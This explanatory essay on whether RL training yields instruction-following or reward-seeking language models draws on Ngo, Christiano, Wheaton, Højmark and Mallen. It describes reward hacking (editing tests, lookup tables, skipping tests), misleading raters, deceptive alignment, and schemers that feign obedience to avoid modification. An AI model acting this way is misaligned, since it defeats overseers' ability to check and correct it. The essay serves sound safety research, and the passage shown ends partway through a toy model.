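# Does a model learn to follow instructions or to seek reward? What it knows about its overseer early in training

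## Two things a model could learn from the same training

In the last part of training a large language model, developers commonly give it tasks, score its answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A model that then does its tasks well may have learned to do what people ask, or to do whatever will score well. Both lead to the same behavior on most tasks, and researchers disagree about which one training tends to produce. Much of the disagreement is about how much a model knows, early in training, about the people and programs that score it.

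### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects a very large body of text and has the model predict how passages continue. After each prediction, an algorithm compares it with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Nobody gives the model instructions at this stage. A pretrained model may have learned a great deal about code, but if someone gives it a bug report, it may write a second one, because on pages of bug reports one report tends to follow another.

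Instruction tuning turns this predictor into a model that answers requests. Suppose a user writes: "This function averages a list of numbers and crashes when the list is empty. It should return 0 there. Please fix it." The developer pairs that request with a corrected function, collects many thousands of such pairs, and trains the model to predict the response from the request. The model is still learning by imitation, and what it learns depends heavily on how good the examples are.

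In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies the request but no example answer. The model writes its own fix, and a person or program scores it. The people and programs that judge a model's outputs during training make up its *overseer*. The part of the overseer that produces the score is the *grader*, and the score is a number called the *reward*. For the averaging function, the grader might be three tests that check that the list [2, 4] gives 3, the list [5] gives 5, and the empty list gives 0. A request such as "explain this function to a beginner" has no mechanical check, so the grader may be a person who rates answers or a *reward model*, a second model that developers train on human judgements to predict how people would rate an output.

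Post-training is the refinement of a model after pretraining. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, work on improving models increasingly concentrates on this stage.

The word "reward" suggests a treat that the model receives. In the usual arrangement it receives nothing of the kind. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ answers request $x$ with output $y$; this rule for turning inputs into actions is the model's *policy*. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward, RL tries to raise the average

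$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

over the training requests $D$, and in the simplest version it does so by moving $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Under this rule, the model writes a fix, the tests score it, and training then changes the parameters to make that fix more likely, by an amount proportional to the score. In practice, developers usually subtract an average from the score first, so that a below-average score makes the fix less likely. The policy's only input is $x$. The reward is applied after the model has finished writing, as a multiplier on the change to the parameters.

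So a model can go through a long RL run without reading any text that mentions its score. Developers can include the score in a later prompt, but the method doesn't require it. The model may still learn that a grader exists, either from text about AI training in its pretraining data or from a test file in the folder where it is working.

### One bug, two policies

Two policies could fix the averaging function. The first, "fix the bug", infers what the user wants the code to do and makes the code do it. The second, "make the tests pass", predicts what the tests will check and makes the code pass. The first policy adds a line that returns 0 for an empty list. The second adds the same line because it predicts that a request about empty lists will come with a test on an empty list. Both score three out of three, and their outputs may match character for character.

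"Fix the bug" is an example of *instruction-following*, doing what the instruction-giver asks whether or not it will score well. "Make the tests pass" is an example of *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper also treats reward-seeking as dependent on context. A model might be reward-seeking on coding tasks that resemble its RL training but not in ordinary chat, so there may not be one answer for the whole model about which of the two it learned.

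The two policies lead to different behavior when the tests are faulty. Suppose one test mistakenly requires the list [1, 2] to give 1 instead of 1.5. A model following "fix the bug" writes a function that returns 1.5, perhaps notes that one test looks wrong, and loses a point. A model following "make the tests pass" writes a function that rounds every average down, which gets full marks but leaves the user with broken code. Tests that cover too few cases have a similar effect. If the grader only tries three lists, a function that looks up three stored answers will pass.

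The two also lead to different behavior when the grader is a person whom the model can mislead. Suppose a rater spends two minutes on the patch and the model's summary of it. A patch that only hides the error message, with a confident summary, may earn the same rating as a real repair and be easier to write. Højmark and colleagues say that when the grader is flawed, a reward-seeker pursues what looks correct over what is correct.

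After release, someone might run the model on private code that has no tests, with nobody rating the result. A model that learned to fix the bug has the same task as before, but one that learned to make the tests pass no longer has a target, because there is no grader and so no fact about what it would approve. That model might act as though a grader were present and do good work, or it might not. Training didn't settle which, because every training case came with a score.

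### Why good scores do not settle it

If two policies give the same outputs on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training cases, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their average rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Take a thousand bug-fixing tasks, ten of them with a faulty test. A flawless bug-fixer scores 990 and a flawless test-passer scores 1,000. Real models are not flawless, and a score of 990 could just as well come from a test-passer that failed on ten hard bugs. The perfect score ought to worry the developer more, but only a developer who knows about the ten faulty tests can see that, and such a developer would normally have repaired them. (The ten extra points all go to the test-passer. Paul Christiano's argument that training favours reward-seeking starts from this asymmetry.)

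In machine learning, the standard remedy for a model that does the right thing for the wrong reason is to train it in situations where the wrong reason leads to the wrong action. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. If the designers put coins elsewhere during training, an agent that runs right scores badly, and training changes it.

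It is much less clear that this works on reward-seeking. Suppose the developer notices the lookup tables and adds a second grader that reads the code and penalises them. A reward-seeking model that recognises the new grader stops writing lookup tables and scores well again. Any case the developer adds comes with a score, and the score is what this policy tracks. Højmark and colleagues conclude that reward-seeking may be hard to remove, though their argument requires the model to anticipate the grader correctly. A reward-seeker that guesses wrong loses reward, and training will change it. They worry that training may correct only the guess, leaving a better-informed reward-seeker.

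The coin game also shows that training can produce a habit instead of an aim. The agent that ran right was pursuing neither the coin nor the reward. It had a habit that happened to be rewarded. A language model might likewise come out of RL with many habits and no overall aim of following instructions or seeking reward.

The user's bug gets fixed either way while a competent grader is watching. The difference matters afterwards, because developers want to rely on models for work that nobody can check well. High scores on checkable work support that reliance only if the model was doing the work for the right reason. Safety tests have the same weakness because they also have graders, and a model that aims at the grader's approval may pass without being safe elsewhere. Why a model seeks approval could matter too. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that pursues approval as an end in itself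 from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. The second kind of model has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect it.

Most of this is inferred from the definition of reward-seeking rather than measured. The only evidence cited for the claim that safety training works less well on such models is a preliminary result from Schoen and others (2025). They found that a form of alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

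### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend, such as the lookup table. It is a kind of behaviour, while reward-seeking is a way of choosing behaviour. Neither implies the other, although people often treat reward hacking as proof of reward-seeking.

A model can hack its reward without any concept of a grader. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an RL agent learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of points, designers or training, and it circled because training had rewarded circling. The same can happen with code. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that always attaches a "skip this test" marker to difficult tests. If skipped tests do not count as failures, this habit raises the model's score, and the model can learn it without ever reasoning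 about scoring.

Conversely, a reward-seeking model may never hack during training. When the test suite is thorough, or the model expects the grader to catch cheating, the best way to get a high score is to fix the code properly.

Hacking is still some evidence of reward-seeking. The safety organisation Redwood Research trained two models by RL on coding tasks with unit tests, and rewarded accepted solutions without checking how the models reached them. Both models learned to edit the test files. They could have learned a narrow trick ("change this file") or a general aim ("get the grader to accept this"). The difference would show in situations where editing the test files doesn't help, because a model with the general aim would look for another way to get accepted. Catching a model skipping one test is therefore fairly weak evidence of broad reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues think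 that sophisticated hacks which carry over to many settings do make it more likely.

### The 2021 exchange, and three meanings of "early"

The question in this form goes back to an exchange in early 2021 between two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. On 17 March 2019, Christiano had published *What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI could go wrong without a sudden coup by a machine. Its first part contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, with the hard-to-measure goals people actually have, such as preventing crime. It predicts that machine learning will widen the gap between how well we can pursue each. Ngo criticised this in a post about the risks of narrow AI, meaning systems without general reasoning ability, and Christiano answered in the comments that he had not been writing about narrow systems. Ngo later said he no longer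 fully endorsed that part of his post, but by then the two had found a more specific disagreement, about whether a capable model trained to carry out instructions would come to care about the instructions or about the ratings. Ngo thought the instructions were more natural, because early in training a model would know little about its overseer and might lack the concept of reward. Christiano replied that models were already responding to quirks in how people labelled and evaluated their outputs.

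"Early" can mean three things here, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

"Early in training" can mean early in a single RL run. Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during the run, and a researcher can compare one from near the start with one from near the end. Højmark and colleagues did this with a run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

It can also mean before RL begins, when no reward has shaped the model and whatever it knows about graders comes from its training text.

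"Early" can also mean early in the succession of models, as the systems of 2021 are early and those of 2026 are late. A 2026 model at the first step of its RL run may have been trained on far more text about RL, graders and test suites than any 2021 model had been by the end of its training. Ngo's claim was about the early periods of one model's training, while Christiano's reply was about the models that existed when he wrote. The reply could therefore be correct without refuting Ngo's claim, unless one adds that later models start RL with the knowledge that earlier ones lacked.

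## The case that early ignorance favours following instructions

Ngo came to his argument while disputing how models would handle tasks that are too slow to train on. Developers can't, for example, give a model thousands of ten-year attempts at cutting a city's crime and score each one. Ngo expected them to train on tasks with quick feedback and rely on the training carrying over to slow ones. He doubted that a model trained this way would learn the goal in Christiano's example, reducing reported crime. Reducing crime reports over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing them over a year, so quick training tasks can't determine what the goal would mean over a year.

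He thought "follow instructions" was different. Developers can train on instructions of every kind, many of them in simulated settings, and the model has already learned from a great deal of human language in pretraining. Ngo expected this to be enough data to pin the concept down. A model that had the concept could then treat the ten-year task as one more instruction. (He did not offer this as a general reason to stop worrying about AI. He also expected training to supply plenty of examples that encourage a model to seek influence.)

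Some evidence supports the claim about pinning down. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, cite InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human ratings to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, which suggests to them that it had learned some representation of obedience that applied across languages. The result is evidence against a narrow habit of answering English requests, but it doesn't distinguish obedience from rating-seeking, because a model seeking high ratings would also answer the French request.

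Variety in training has the same limit. If a developer trains only on bug fixes, "fix bugs" and "follow instructions" fit the data equally well. Adding translations and recipes rules out "fix bugs", but Christiano pointed out that "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" fits all three tasks. Ngo therefore needed another reason to expect obedience, and he gave one while warning that his intuitions were very fuzzy and that he wouldn't be surprised if they were wrong.

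### The policy sees instructions and not reward

Ngo imagined a policy that receives an instruction from a person, talks with the person to clarify it, and then acts. The policy's input includes the instruction and the clarifications, but the reward is used only afterwards, to update the policy. He thought keeping rewards out of the input was safer and more useful.

Ngo next suggested that for most of training, the policy may have no concept of reward but will have a concept of what people intend. Acting on people's intentions is a very good proxy for getting reward, so training can produce a high-scoring policy from a concept the policy already has. Ngo concluded that the policy's goals would more naturally concern human intentions than human feedback. Later in the exchange, he added that early in training a model would have little information about what the overseer knows, or even about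 whether an overseer exists, and it is hard to aim at someone's ratings without some idea of who is rating and what they can check.

A policy observes the words of an instruction, but it has to infer the intention behind them, just as it has to infer the reward. The user with the averaging function asked for 0 on an empty list, but the policy has to guess whether that user would also like a warning message and whether the tests will check for one. It makes both guesses from the same text. A network can learn to make either guess, and RL will strengthen whichever leads to higher scores, even if the policy never reads a score. So hiding the reward does not by itself stop a policy from predicting it.

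Inferring what a request's author wants is easier for a model than inferring what a hidden grader rewards, and this does support Ngo's argument. A request contains a lot of evidence about what its author wants, and a model practises this kind of inference throughout pretraining, because guessing what a writer is after helps to predict the next words. The same request may contain almost no evidence about a hidden grader, especially if the developer uses a different grader for each kind of task. Read this way, the argument depends on how much the model knows about the author and the grader, and it gets weaker as pretraining data includes more about how developers grade models.

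### Before the model can fool anyone

Ngo conceded that where a person can be misled, a policy that aims to look as if it is doing the task will get more reward than one that aims to do it. But he argued that the model won't be very good at fooling people for most of its training, so he was optimistic that its core motivation would stay closer to doing what the human says.

A small model (not Ngo's own) makes the role of skill clearer. Suppose that on a fraction $p$ of tasks a sufficiently clever answer could fool the overseer. A deception that works earns $g$ more than honest work, a deception that the overseer catches earns $c$ less, and the model succeeds with probability $q$. If it tries on every such task, its average gain over the honest policy is

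$$\Delta = p\,\big[\,q\,g - (1-q)\,c\,\big],$$

which is positive only if $q > c/(g+c)$. With $g = 0.2$ and $c = 0.8$, the model has to succeed more than four times in five. A beginner that succeeds one time in ten loses 0.7 on each attempt, and RL will train it out of trying.

A rating-seeker with sound judgement would not try to deceive its overseer while the attempt was likely to fail. Until it became good enough at deceiving, it would do the work honestly and score exactly as well as the obedient policy. Lack of skill therefore removes the pressure towards rating-seeking but creates no pressure against it, so this half of Ngo's case does little on its own. The other half, that a model without a concept of reward cannot be aiming at it, is supposed to break the tie.

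The argument also assumes that a model needs skill to gain reward from the overseer's mistakes, but some mistakes take no skill to exploit. If raters prefer longer answers, a model can gain reward as soon as it happens to write longer ones. Christiano's main reply starts from quirks like this.

Even under Ngo's assumptions, the protection is temporary, because $q$ rises as the model improves. Once $q$ passes the threshold, rating-seeking becomes the better strategy. The early period then matters only if the motives formed during it persist through later training.

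### The comparison with evolution

Ngo supported the claim about concepts with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection acts on fitness, which is success in leaving descendants, but humans did not evolve a concept of fitness. Our ancestors wanted food, sex and standing in the group, and those who acted on these desires tended to leave descendants.

The analogy is good evidence that a process can select very hard for a quantity and still produce capable agents that never think about it. Anyone who argues that RL must produce reward-seekers simply because it selects for reward has to explain why the same reasoning fails for people.

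The analogy with evolution is much weaker evidence about what the agents will want instead. Evolution did not make humans obedient to anybody. Christiano observed in the same exchange that many human desires look like plausible generalisations of fitness, such as wanting children even in unfamiliar circumstances or caring about a distant legacy, although he agreed that people also want many things that are more or less accidental. Evolution also produced a desire for approval. Ngo and colleagues give the example that humans evolved to seek the approval of local peers, and many now seek it from very large numbers of strangers through social media. Seeking a grader's approval seems at least as close to that case as following a user's instructions does, so one could take the analogy as a reason to expect rating-seeking.

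The comparison also fails on the point Ngo most needed. Our ancestors could not learn about fitness, because nobody worked out natural selection until long after human motives had formed. A language model can learn about RL from its pretraining data, before any reward has changed it. Ngo's comparison therefore suits a pretrained network less well than one that starts with no knowledge of the world and learns from reward alone.

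Developers can also intervene in ways that evolution could not. Christiano thought they could choose training procedures much more likely to generalise than evolution was, and he considered animal breeding one of the best available comparisons. He thought breeding for friendliness was plausible but challenging, and he did not expect friendliness to survive if it were extended without limit. He had more hope for short steps, in which each helpful model is a little smarter than the last and helps train the next.

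### Feedback for training and feedback for judging

Ngo's second argument does not depend on what the model knows early in training. He distinguished feedback cheap enough to train on from feedback that people can collect once a model is in use. Training requires a score for each of a huge number of attempts, while judging a finished system requires far fewer verdicts, so each can cost more and take longer. Another participant suggested that the second kind of feedback might be 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive. Ngo also thought the gap would be several orders of magnitude, and he imagined whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people working for years, studying the effects of the most powerful systems.

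Suppose a developer trains a model to maintain accounting software, and a rater spends ten minutes on each patch. A year after release, auditors go through the accounts and find them in order. A model aiming only to satisfy the rater would probably have left some defects that a ten-minute check can't reveal but the auditors would have found. A model trying to do the job would satisfy both the rater and the auditors. So would a model that wanted the approval of whoever examines its work, however late and however thoroughly, but that is a rather specific goal to have learned from training that never included an auditor. Ngo claimed more generally that the more the two kinds of feedback differ, the fewer motives would do well on both but badly by what people would want on reflection.

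He also allowed that a model with aims of its own might satisfy every evaluator in order to be left alone. But he found it hard to picture a model deceiving people on this scale without deciding to seize power, which would be a different failure from the one under discussion.

The argument assumes that a model has already passed the long evaluation and considers what people could infer from that. It gives no reason to expect a model to pass. People might also select for passing. Christiano pointed out that if a company tries many training methods and keeps whichever does best after a year, the yearly evaluation becomes a form of training. Ngo replied that this selection is very weak because it is so slow. Ten years allow only ten successive rounds of one-year evaluations. He thought nearly all human optimisation comes from deliberate design plus trial and error over days or weeks.

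Christiano's deeper objection was that the two kinds of feedback differ only in degree. Both are people's judgements of how well things seem to have gone, and what people really want is something else, which they can hardly define. So a model that generalises smoothly may go from pleasing the quick rater to pleasing the slow one without ever learning to pursue what both are trying to measure. He estimated that moving from one-second to one-month feedback spans roughly six orders of magnitude, and moving from one month to two years adds only about one more. He also expected developers to narrow the gap. He thought it seemed quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, and developers could train a second model to predict the slow verdicts and use its predictions as reward.

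Neither Ngo nor Christiano had data on this, and cost may be the wrong thing to measure. An auditor who traces the payments can find an error that a rater reading the patch could not. A more expensive rater who shares the first rater's misconception will approve the same mistake even after a week of study. Ngo's inference is strong when the late evaluation catches the kind of errors the training grader makes, but if the evaluation repeats those errors, Christiano's objection holds regardless of cost.

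### Learning the goal before having a reason to fake it

David Wheaton's 2023 essay *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a fuller argument from the order in which a model acquires its abilities. The essay concerns *deceptive alignment*, in which a model that has picked up the wrong goal understands that it is in training and cooperates so that it can escape oversight and pursue that goal later. Wheaton says this requires four things: the model must pursue goals at all, have goals that reach beyond the current training episode, understand what its trainers want, and have *situational awareness*, which here includes knowing that its present actions affect how training will change it.

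Wheaton argues that pretraining is unlikely to supply the long-term goals or the situational awareness. The training algorithm scores each predicted word separately, so a model gains nothing by doing worse on one word for the sake of a later one. A second obstacle is that long-term goals and situational awareness help a model deceive its trainers only when it has both. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, makes small changes that improve performance immediately, so on Wheaton's account it has no tendency to produce either one while the other is missing.

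Pretraining gives a model an understanding of ordinary ethical constraints and of what it means to follow directions. When later training begins, the developers also tell the model in plain language what they want. Wheaton says training then only has to point the model's goals at concepts it already has, using cases where a wrong goal leads to worse answers. Training can also correct a flawed understanding. If a model aims at its own mistaken idea of what the trainers want, it has no separate goal to hide, so it acts on the mistake, loses reward, and training corrects it. A model that wanted to make paperclips and separately understood its trainers could start pretending to share their goal at once. The danger is therefore that a long-term goal forms before, or at about the same time as, an understanding of the trainers' goal. Wheaton thinks this order is very unlikely, because teaching a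 model to care about distant outcomes is slow and difficult, while developers work on direction-following from the start.

Readers of the essay disputed several of these steps. One argued that a pretrained model has already learned to predict people who have long-term plans and who act more loyal to their employers than they are, so the parts of deceptive alignment may all be present before RL starts. Another noted that Wheaton assumes a fixed training goal. If developers train a model towards one goal and later towards another, the model can already have the first goal before it learns of the second.

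Wheaton acknowledges the main limitation of his argument for the choice between instructions and reward. He sets aside "direct reward optimizers", models that aim straight at reward, and told a commenter that they are a much more plausible source of risk than deceptive alignment. His mechanism gives no protection against them. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns the most reward, and where graders make mistakes, that means pleasing the graders. A model that already understands direction-following from pretraining may well understand grading too, in which case training could just as easily teach it to aim for high ratings. The ordering argument makes it less likely that a model fakes obedience to serve an unrelated goal, but it doesn't make Christiano's alternative any less likely.

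### What Ngo later kept and what he changed

The first version of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, which Ngo published in August 2022 and later extended with Chan and Mindermann, follows a hypothetical, very capable model through successive phases of training. In the early phase the model learns a mixture of goals, because several kinds of goal are correlated with reward across many tasks. Developers deliberately reward obedience and honesty. Answers that merely sound plausible also tend to score well, so the model may learn to aim for plausibility. Curiosity or making money may be useful so often that the model values them for their own sake. Ngo expected obedience and the other intended goals to influence behaviour most in this phase, because the model can't yet manage complicated deceptions and people will gradually notice and penalise behaviour that departs from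 those goals. He had said something similar in 2021.

This changes once the model develops situational awareness. A model that can reason about what its supervisors will notice can follow instructions most of the time and depart from them when doing so earns more reward and is hard to detect. Ngo argued that from then on, misaligned goals lead to the most reward, and training strengthens them at the expense of obedience. Developers who see less deception as training goes on won't know whether the model has become more honest or only better at avoiding detection.

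The 2024 version discusses this behaviour as situationally aware reward hacking. Ngo and colleagues say a model only has to detect that different behaviours earn reward in different parts of its training. This requires neither planning nor far-reaching goals, so it could begin well before anyone would describe the model as seeking reward. They suggest that such hacking could then strengthen a tendency to reason about the feedback itself, which is one way a model might come to seek a high score. Even without such hacking, if supervisors hold the same false beliefs across many tasks, a model may learn to be as convincing as possible, because that earns more reward than telling the truth. Both arguments rely on the rule of thumb that models tend to learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward. In 2021 Ngo had counted the close match between intentions and reward in favour of obedience,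 but under this rule the places where the match fails count against obedience.

So Ngo did revise his view, mostly about what happens after the early period. The 2021 argument assumed that the motives a model forms while it is bad at deception remain its core motives. In his revised account, obedience weakens, though he notes in a footnote that early motives may persist, much as drives that evolution fixed in our animal ancestors, such as curiosity and territoriality, still move people today. Another footnote bears on the premise of ignorance. In its example, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was told that a conspiracy theorist would score its answer and asked when people first landed on the Moon. It chose the answer that they never had.

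## The case that models learn to seek high ratings anyway

Christiano wrote in the comments on Ngo's 2021 post, *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, that a very natural version of "follow instructions" is to do whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly.

In the averaging function example, the request leaves open whether to rename a badly named variable and whether to add a comment. "Do what this user would rate highly if asked" settles both questions, at least in principle, because someone could ask the user, whereas "Follow the spirit of the request" settles them only once somebody has said what the spirit is. Christiano thought the ratings goal was, informally, the better specified of the two, so Ngo's argument had to rest on some other sense of "specified".

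This is a fair point about the training process, which computes a rating for every answer but not the spirit of the request. It is a weaker point about the model, which has to infer both. "Seeking high ratings" can also describe rather different goals. A user who understood the code perfectly would rate a real repair above a change that hid the failure, so a model seeking that user's ratings would act just like an obedient one. The two models would behave differently only when the rater is mistaken or is someone other than the user. Christiano had such a rater in mind when he imagined models generalising narrowly, to the evaluation process that developers had used in training.

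Christiano also argued that the difference between short and long tasks doesn't help predict whether training produces an obedient model or a rating-seeking one. Ngo had stressed how little a ten-minute task resembles a ten-year one, but Christiano answered that a ten-year task is equally unfamiliar to both kinds of model.

He also thought that a policy that follows instructions without regard to what the training process rewards would quite likely perform significantly worse on the training set. An obedient model does lose points to faulty tests, as in the earlier example of a thousand tasks, but the loss may be small, and it scores lower only than a model that can tell what those tests require.

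Ngo found the broad goal of pleasing the instruction-giver more plausible than the task-specific goals he had first taken Christiano to mean, but said he had no strong opinion on how likely it was. He then gave the argument from early ignorance. In a two-line reply, Christiano said he had the impression that models were beginning to "respond to quirks of the labeling or evaluation process" and could more or less form a simple picture of how developers oversaw them. He gave no examples. Reacting to a quirk also requires less understanding than modelling an overseer, and only the ability to model an overseer would undermine Ngo's argument.

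Christiano admitted that "seek high ratings" is underspecified too. The target could be the number that the training algorithm uses, the entry in the dataset, or whatever the sensors record. These match during training but could differ afterwards. A released model might even be able to confirm that no training process is evaluating it. For some versions of the goal, he wrote, this would lead to a kind of existential crisis, because training had not shown the model what to aim for in that case.

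### How pessimistic Christiano was

He still didn't claim that training would almost always go wrong. He often argued with people more pessimistic than he was, and told them that the chance of some "nice" generalisation, such as friendliness, is at least 25% or 50% if people really try. He was equally happy to argue the pessimistic side and say that the chance is at most 50% or 75%. He wasn't sure that his estimate differed much from Ngo's.

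He also thought it pretty likely that training would yield arbitrary motives, reward-maximisation, or something in between. He thought it made little difference which, since both seemed bad and people could avert them in the same way. He worried more that developers might be unable to learn from experience. A company could try ten training methods and compare the results after a year, but both kinds of bad generalisation would produce behaviour that looks good over long periods, so the company could not tell from the comparison which method had produced the model that people wanted.

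### Telling the truth or predicting the answer key

Later in 2021 Christiano moved to a simpler question-answering setting and defined the two candidates more exactly. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a developer trains an AI both to make money and to answer questions about the world. People write the training answers, and the developer uses only questions that people can answer reliably. Suppose the AI buys a stock because it has inferred from a month of talks between executives that a merger is coming. The developer wants to hear about the merger and the talks.

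The *intended policy* answers questions honestly and as well as it can, by putting what the model has worked out about the world into words. The *instrumental policy* games the loss, the error score that training pushes down, just as RL pushes reward up. It answers well only because good answers get a low loss. Its simplest form predicts what a person would have answered. The two policies agree on every question that people can answer, so they agree on the whole training set. The instrumental policy might say of the stock that the shares looked cheap, because a person who knew nothing about the talks would have said so.

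The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a starker example, using the names *direct translator* and *human simulator* for much the same pair. In one possible world a diamond is still on its pedestal and in another it is gone, but a person would observe exactly the same thing in both. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

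Christiano gave two reasons why training might find the instrumental policy first. One is that the training answers may contain predictable errors. Suppose raters regularly misread a certain kind of chart. The honest policy gives the true reading and is marked wrong, while the instrumental policy reproduces the misreading and gets a lower loss. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, he concluded that if developers keep collecting data, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will end at the instrumental policy, however strongly the learning process initially favoured honesty. This is because the bad labels accumulate until they outweigh any fixed preference for honesty.

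This argument depends on the rater's errors being predictable. If a rater hits the wrong key once in a thousand answers, neither policy can predict the mistake, so both lose equally. The conclusion also concerns where training would end if it continued indefinitely, so we can infer little from it about how far a run of ordinary length will get.

Christiano's other reason is that a model that trades shares already has to predict people. It can become a rating-seeker with little more than a pointer to one of those predictions, the one about what a person will write into the training set. An honest reporter needs rules for putting the model's own knowledge into natural language, and Christiano thought those rules contain a lot of detail that can't be compressed. In his invented figures, the model of the world might take a trillion bits to specify, the honest reporter another 10,000, and the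 predictor of human answers only 1,000. If a learning process favoured simpler solutions so strictly that each extra bit halved the odds, the 9,000-bit difference would favour the predictor by a factor of $2^{9000}$.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and it isn't clear that they would look like this in a language model. In Christiano's example, a model learns about the world from video and must then learn to talk about it. A language model learns about the world from text, so it may already have learned much of the translation when RL begins. It has also had a great deal of practice at predicting what people write. Pretraining may therefore have made both policies easy to learn, in which case the argument from reuse gives neither much of an advantage.

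A reader of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that a question can be answered correctly in many ways, but even an honest model trained by imitation has to use the wording a person would have used. To do that, it needs a fairly good understanding of how people think, which is most of what the instrumental policy requires. Christiano agreed that developers would have to do something clever to make the intended policy even plausibly optimal. He suggested replacing imitation with a judge trained to recognise when one answer is unambiguously worse than another, and penalising only the worse answers, so that an honest reply would not lose reward for unusual wording.

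He also proposed, more ambitiously, training one model to give both an honest answer and a prediction of the human answer, and requiring the two to agree on a carefully checked set of questions. Most conceivable models of people would fail that requirement, so it supplies information about how people behave that the learning process would otherwise have to find separately. On his invented figures, specifying both answers takes 11,000 bits and the agreement saves 10,000, so the total is the same as for the instrumental policy alone. This would remove the instrumental policy's advantage without giving honesty one. To favour honesty, he wanted a second, more careful labelling process to catch some of the first one's mistakes, so that a model that merely predicted the ordinary labeller would get those cases wrong.

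Christiano thought almost every specific part of this was relatively unlikely to hold up. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that grew out of work with him, found many problems and patched some of them. Christiano remained reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with his two reasons why the simple training strategy might fail, though he knew of many others.

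In earlier writing on the same two policies, he made a concession that brings him quite close to Ngo. He wrote that when a model is very weak, aiming at a low loss may work much worse than reporting honestly, because the model doesn't understand the loss very well. He expected this disadvantage to disappear by the time models reached human level. He also thought it would be pretty bad news if safety depended on a smart model failing to understand its own situation, since that kind of protection tends to break down over time.

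### Motives that get themselves selected

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, generalizes the argument in what he calls the *behavioral selection model*. Training can strengthen or weaken a motive, and on this account a motive survives if it causes actions that lead training to strengthen it. For example, a motive might lead an AI to write a patch that passes the tests. The AI then receives reward, and training strengthens whatever produced the patch, including the motive. The motive therefore goes on to influence the version of the AI that people eventually use.

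Three families of motive do well by this standard. Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research) describes *fitness-seekers* as models that aim at being selected or at something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. *Schemers* want to be selected as a means to a later goal, such as long-term power. *Kludges* are bundles of narrower drives, like copying expected outputs into the code and flattering the user, that together happen to score as well as possible. The best version of each behaves much the same in training, so selection doesn't favor one over the others, and the case for fitness-seekers needs extra premises.

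Mallen offers two arguments. The first, against kludges, is that a single goal that applies everywhere may be reinforced in more situations than a narrow drive. The second, against schemers, is that a schemer needs extra reasoning about when seeking reward serves its real goal, and it may lose that reasoning if training never uses it. A fitness-seeker has a simple goal and doesn't need the extra reasoning. But Mallen calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, partly because developers can make better motives competitive. One technique, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that openly asks for the reward hack. A model that exploits a faulty test is then following instructions, so obedience no longer lowers its score.

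Reward is only one of the things a fitness-seeker might pursue. A model could aim at the reward for a whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a score. Or it could aim at the *return* on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With a single reward at the end of an episode, which is standard for language models, these two aims lead to the same behaviour. A third possibility is a model that aims to be deployed and will give up reward to achieve that. Mallen describes an "honest test" that could distinguish it from the other two, in which developers truthfully offer the model control over its own training inside a sealed environment. If it believes the offer, a model that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum. A model that cares about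 being deployed should decline, because it can foresee that developers would get rid of a model that accepted. So if developers notice a reward-seeker and train against the behaviour they saw, they may be left with a model whose aims are harder to notice.

One of the cases in Mallen's appendix is very close to Christiano's "natural version". Mallen imagines an assistant that aims to carry out requests as users intend them, but training has distorted its idea of what they intend, so it believes the user wants whatever gets rewarded. It behaves mostly like a reward-seeker, except that it might change course if someone convinced it that the user didn't want what was being rewarded. Ngo had hoped that a concept of human intentions, learned in pretraining, would anchor a model's goals. In this example the model keeps the concept, but faulty ratings gradually change its content.

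### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post that offers a mathematical toy model, tries to work out when RL would produce reward-seeking reasoning in a model that hardly ever starts with it. On one kind of task, the average reward is

$$\bar R = w\,s + (1-w)\,\ell,$$

where $w$ is the chance that the model reasons about how it will be graded, $s$ is its average reward when it does, and $\ell$ its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that task. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Reward-seeking can win in two ways. It may earn more from the start, with the specific skill improving too slowly to catch up, or it may improve so quickly that it overtakes.

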